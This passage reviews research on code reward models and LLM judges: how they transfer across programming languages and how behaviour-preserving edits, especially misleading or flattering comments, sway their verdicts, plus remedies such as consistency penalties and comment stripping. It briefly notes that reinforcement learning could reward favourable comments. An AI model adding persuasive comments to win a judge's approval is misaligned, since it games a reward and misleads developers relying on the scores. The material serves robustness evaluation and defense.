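| C++ | 28.0 | 32.9 | 33.2 | 5.2 |
| Java | 26.8 | 32.9 | 34.8 | 8.0 |
| JavaScript | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 1.2 |
| Go | 21.4 | 24.4 | 25.0 | 3.6 |

Choosing among candidates with CodeScaler gives better results than a single attempt in every language. The gain is almost twice as large in Java as in Python, even though Python was very probably the only language in CodeScaler's code training. The gain in JavaScript is small, but there may have been few problems with a correct candidate to choose, so this isn't evidence that CodeScaler scores JavaScript inaccurately.

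Skywork-Reward-V2, the model CodeScaler was trained from, did nearly as well. The two models differ by at most 1.9 points, or about three problems. Most of the skill in other languages therefore existed before the code training, and the experiment mainly shows that this training didn't reduce it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that CodeScaler learned properties of correct programs that hold in any language, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

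In a more controlled comparison, Paul and colleagues trained versions of Themis-RM-8B on 50,000 preference pairs each and varied the languages. The table gives preference accuracy over all five qualities, in per cent.

| Training pairs | C | C# | C++ | Go | Java | JavaScript | Python | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight languages | 84.63 | 82.91 | 83.57 | 87.95 | 87.11 | 83.58 | 85.24 | 85.31 |
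| Python only | 72.09 | 69.52 | 69.75 | 72.56 | 73.51 | 83.44 | 86.01 | 78.62 |
| Java only | 80.32 | 78.51 | 79.55 | 75.36 | 87.91 | 82.11 | 81.40 | 81.42 |

The average also includes Ruby. Compared with training on Python alone, training on all eight languages added 12 to 16 points in C, C#, C++, Go and Java. Python dropped by less than one point, which is within the margin of error. A developer with a fixed number of pairs therefore has little reason to collect them all in one language, unless the scorer will be used only on that language.

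Paul and colleagues conclude that Python training transfers better to other dynamically typed languages, in which variables have no declared type, and that Java training transfers better to statically typed ones. The results clearly support the claim about Python, since the version trained on Python did almost as well in JavaScript and Ruby as in Python. The version trained on Java beat the Python version in C, C#, C++ and Go, but it still did worse in those languages than in JavaScript and Python, so the claim about Java is true only in comparison with the Python version.

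They also describe the differences between languages as small for every version, which doesn't fit the Python version's range of 69.5% to 86.0%. The languages have different mixtures of test pairs (all 188 C# pairs come from commits, for example), so comparisons within a column are more reliable than comparisons across a row. The underlying Qwen3 model had very probably trained on code in all eight languages, so none was completely new to the scorer.

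### Edits that leave behaviour unchanged

Renaming `n` to `limit` in candidate A does not change the function's results, so a correctness score should stay the same, though a readability score might reasonably change. The same is true of adding a comment, because Python ignores comments.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues built their altered test set by trying twelve kinds of edit on models they hadn't yet trained as judges and keeping the six that misled the models most. All six add a remark about the program, while changes to names and layout misled the models less. The researchers added favourable remarks to the wrong candidates and unfavourable ones to the correct candidate, so every edit works against the right answer.

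The largest judge in the first table lost 4 points on these lists, while the other two lost 9 or 10. The recipe made a large difference here too, since the recipes that used less compute lost 9 to 14 points at 14 billion parameters.

Paul and colleagues tested scalar models on pairs from the same altered set. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Reward model | C++ | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
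| Themis-RM-32B | 81.43% | 82.09% | 83.02% |
| CodeScaler-8B | 73.28% | 71.70% | 75.43% |
| Themis-RM-8B | 72.04% | 73.48% | 74.54% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 62.41% | 65.33% | 64.76% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 56.81% | 56.78% | 57.65% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 53.19% | 52.44% | 54.47% |
| Themis-RM-0.6B | 53.11% | 50.16% | 53.14% |

There are no results for the same pairs without the edits, so the table doesn't show how much the edits lowered each model's accuracy. Skywork-Reward-V2 ranks unaltered contest programs fairly well, so the edits are probably the main cause of its low score.

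The 14-billion-parameter reasoning judge chose correctly on 83.7% of lists with up to five programs, about as often as Themis-RM-32B did on pairs, which are easier. This supports Venkatkrishna and colleagues' argument that reasoning judges are less brittle than scalar models. However, their judge had trained on programs by the same language models and was told in its prompt that exactly one candidate was correct.

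### How comments shift a judge's verdict

The most detailed evidence on individual edits comes from language models used as judges without special training. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took contest solutions in five languages, 200 correct and 200 incorrect in each, and removed all comments. They applied six kinds of edit and had six language models judge each program separately. Every model's verdicts changed. GPT-4o's accuracy fell most, by 26.7 points, on correct Java programs whose added comments misdescribed the task.

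This table shows how often GPT-4o judged Python programs to be correct.

| Added comment | Correct programs | Incorrect programs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 47.8 points |
| Favourable | 92.2% | 49.0% | 43.2 points |
| Misleading | 60.5% | 17.5% | 43.0 points |

Each kind of comment made GPT-4o either more lenient or more severe towards correct and incorrect programs alike, but it still separated the two groups almost as well as before. Comments do much more damage when they differ between candidates. If the incorrect programs have favourable comments and the correct ones have misleading comments, the difference between the two groups shrinks to 11.5 points. The altered lists from Venkatkrishna and colleagues pair comments with programs in this way, so they measure something close to the worst case.

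In reinforcement learning, even a small shift could reward favourable comments and make them more common.

Moon and colleagues found that larger models weren't reliably more robust, and that the judges remained vulnerable even when they wrote test cases before giving a verdict. Most of these models date from 2024, so current judges may do better.

Persuasive text can also come from outside the program. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of three language-model judges, includes edits that attach an explanation to one of two candidates without changing the code. CodeScaler reads only the code, so such explanations cannot affect its scores.

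### Surface cues or narrow training data

Scorers may fail on altered or unfamiliar code because they rely on surface cues, or because their training data lack variety. The two explanations overlap, since a network is more likely to learn a misleading cue if nothing in its training data contradicts it.

The results from Moon and colleagues are direct evidence that surface cues affect scores, because the comments changed but the code that runs didn't. Models also seem to have trouble following code that is written differently but behaves the same. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) tested language models on predicting a program's output, and even leading commercial models became much less stable after edits that preserved its behaviour.

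The comparison between languages is the best evidence for the training data explanation, because every version of Themis-RM had the same number of pairs. The gap of almost 18 points between CodeScaler and Skywork-Reward-V2 on altered Python programs also suggests that training matters, because CodeScaler differs from its starting model only in its further training on programs labelled by tests. Comments do not affect test results, so a comment that contradicts the code does not improve a program's label. The source of the labels may therefore matter as much as the variety of the programs.

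One experiment suggests that more varied training data is not enough to make judges robust. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter judges on a mixture of all four conditions, with favourable and unfavourable remarks placed at random. For four of the five recipes, accuracy on altered programs changed by less than one point. With the full recipe it was 34.1%, lower than the 41.0% in the first table, though the two runs may have had different limits on reasoning length. Judges this small do little better than guessing on altered code, so a larger one might benefit more from the mixture. But the 14-billion-parameter judge lost only 4 points without training on any altered programs, so size and training method can provide much of the robustness.

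### Remedies

One remedy is to train the scorer to give similar scores to different versions of the same answer. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested this on general-purpose reward models by penalizing different scores for an answer and its paraphrase. They compared this method with ordinary training and with adding altered copies to the training data. The table gives preference accuracy on the reasoning category, which covers code and mathematics.

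| Training method | Original answers | Altered answers | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 points |
| Extra altered data | 85.2% | 67.0% | 18.2 points |
| Penalty on score differences | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 points |

The penalty worked better than extra data alone, and it helped with kinds of edits not used in training. But about three-quarters of the drop remained, and the penalty lowered accuracy on the original answers by 1.7 points. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) tested another training method, CROME, on the same benchmark. Both studies concern general-purpose models, so the benefit for a code reward model might be larger or smaller.

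Developers can also automatically remove all comments before scoring code for correctness. The original programs in the study by Moon and colleagues had no comments, so removing them would exactly undo four of the six kinds of edit. It wouldn't undo changes to variable names or remove unused functions, and it would be unsuitable for readability scores, which should take comments into account.

Developers can check a scorer for these weaknesses without correctness labels by renaming variables or changing comments in programs from their own policy, then scoring both versions. Since the edits don't change what the programs do, any large difference in a correctness score is an error.
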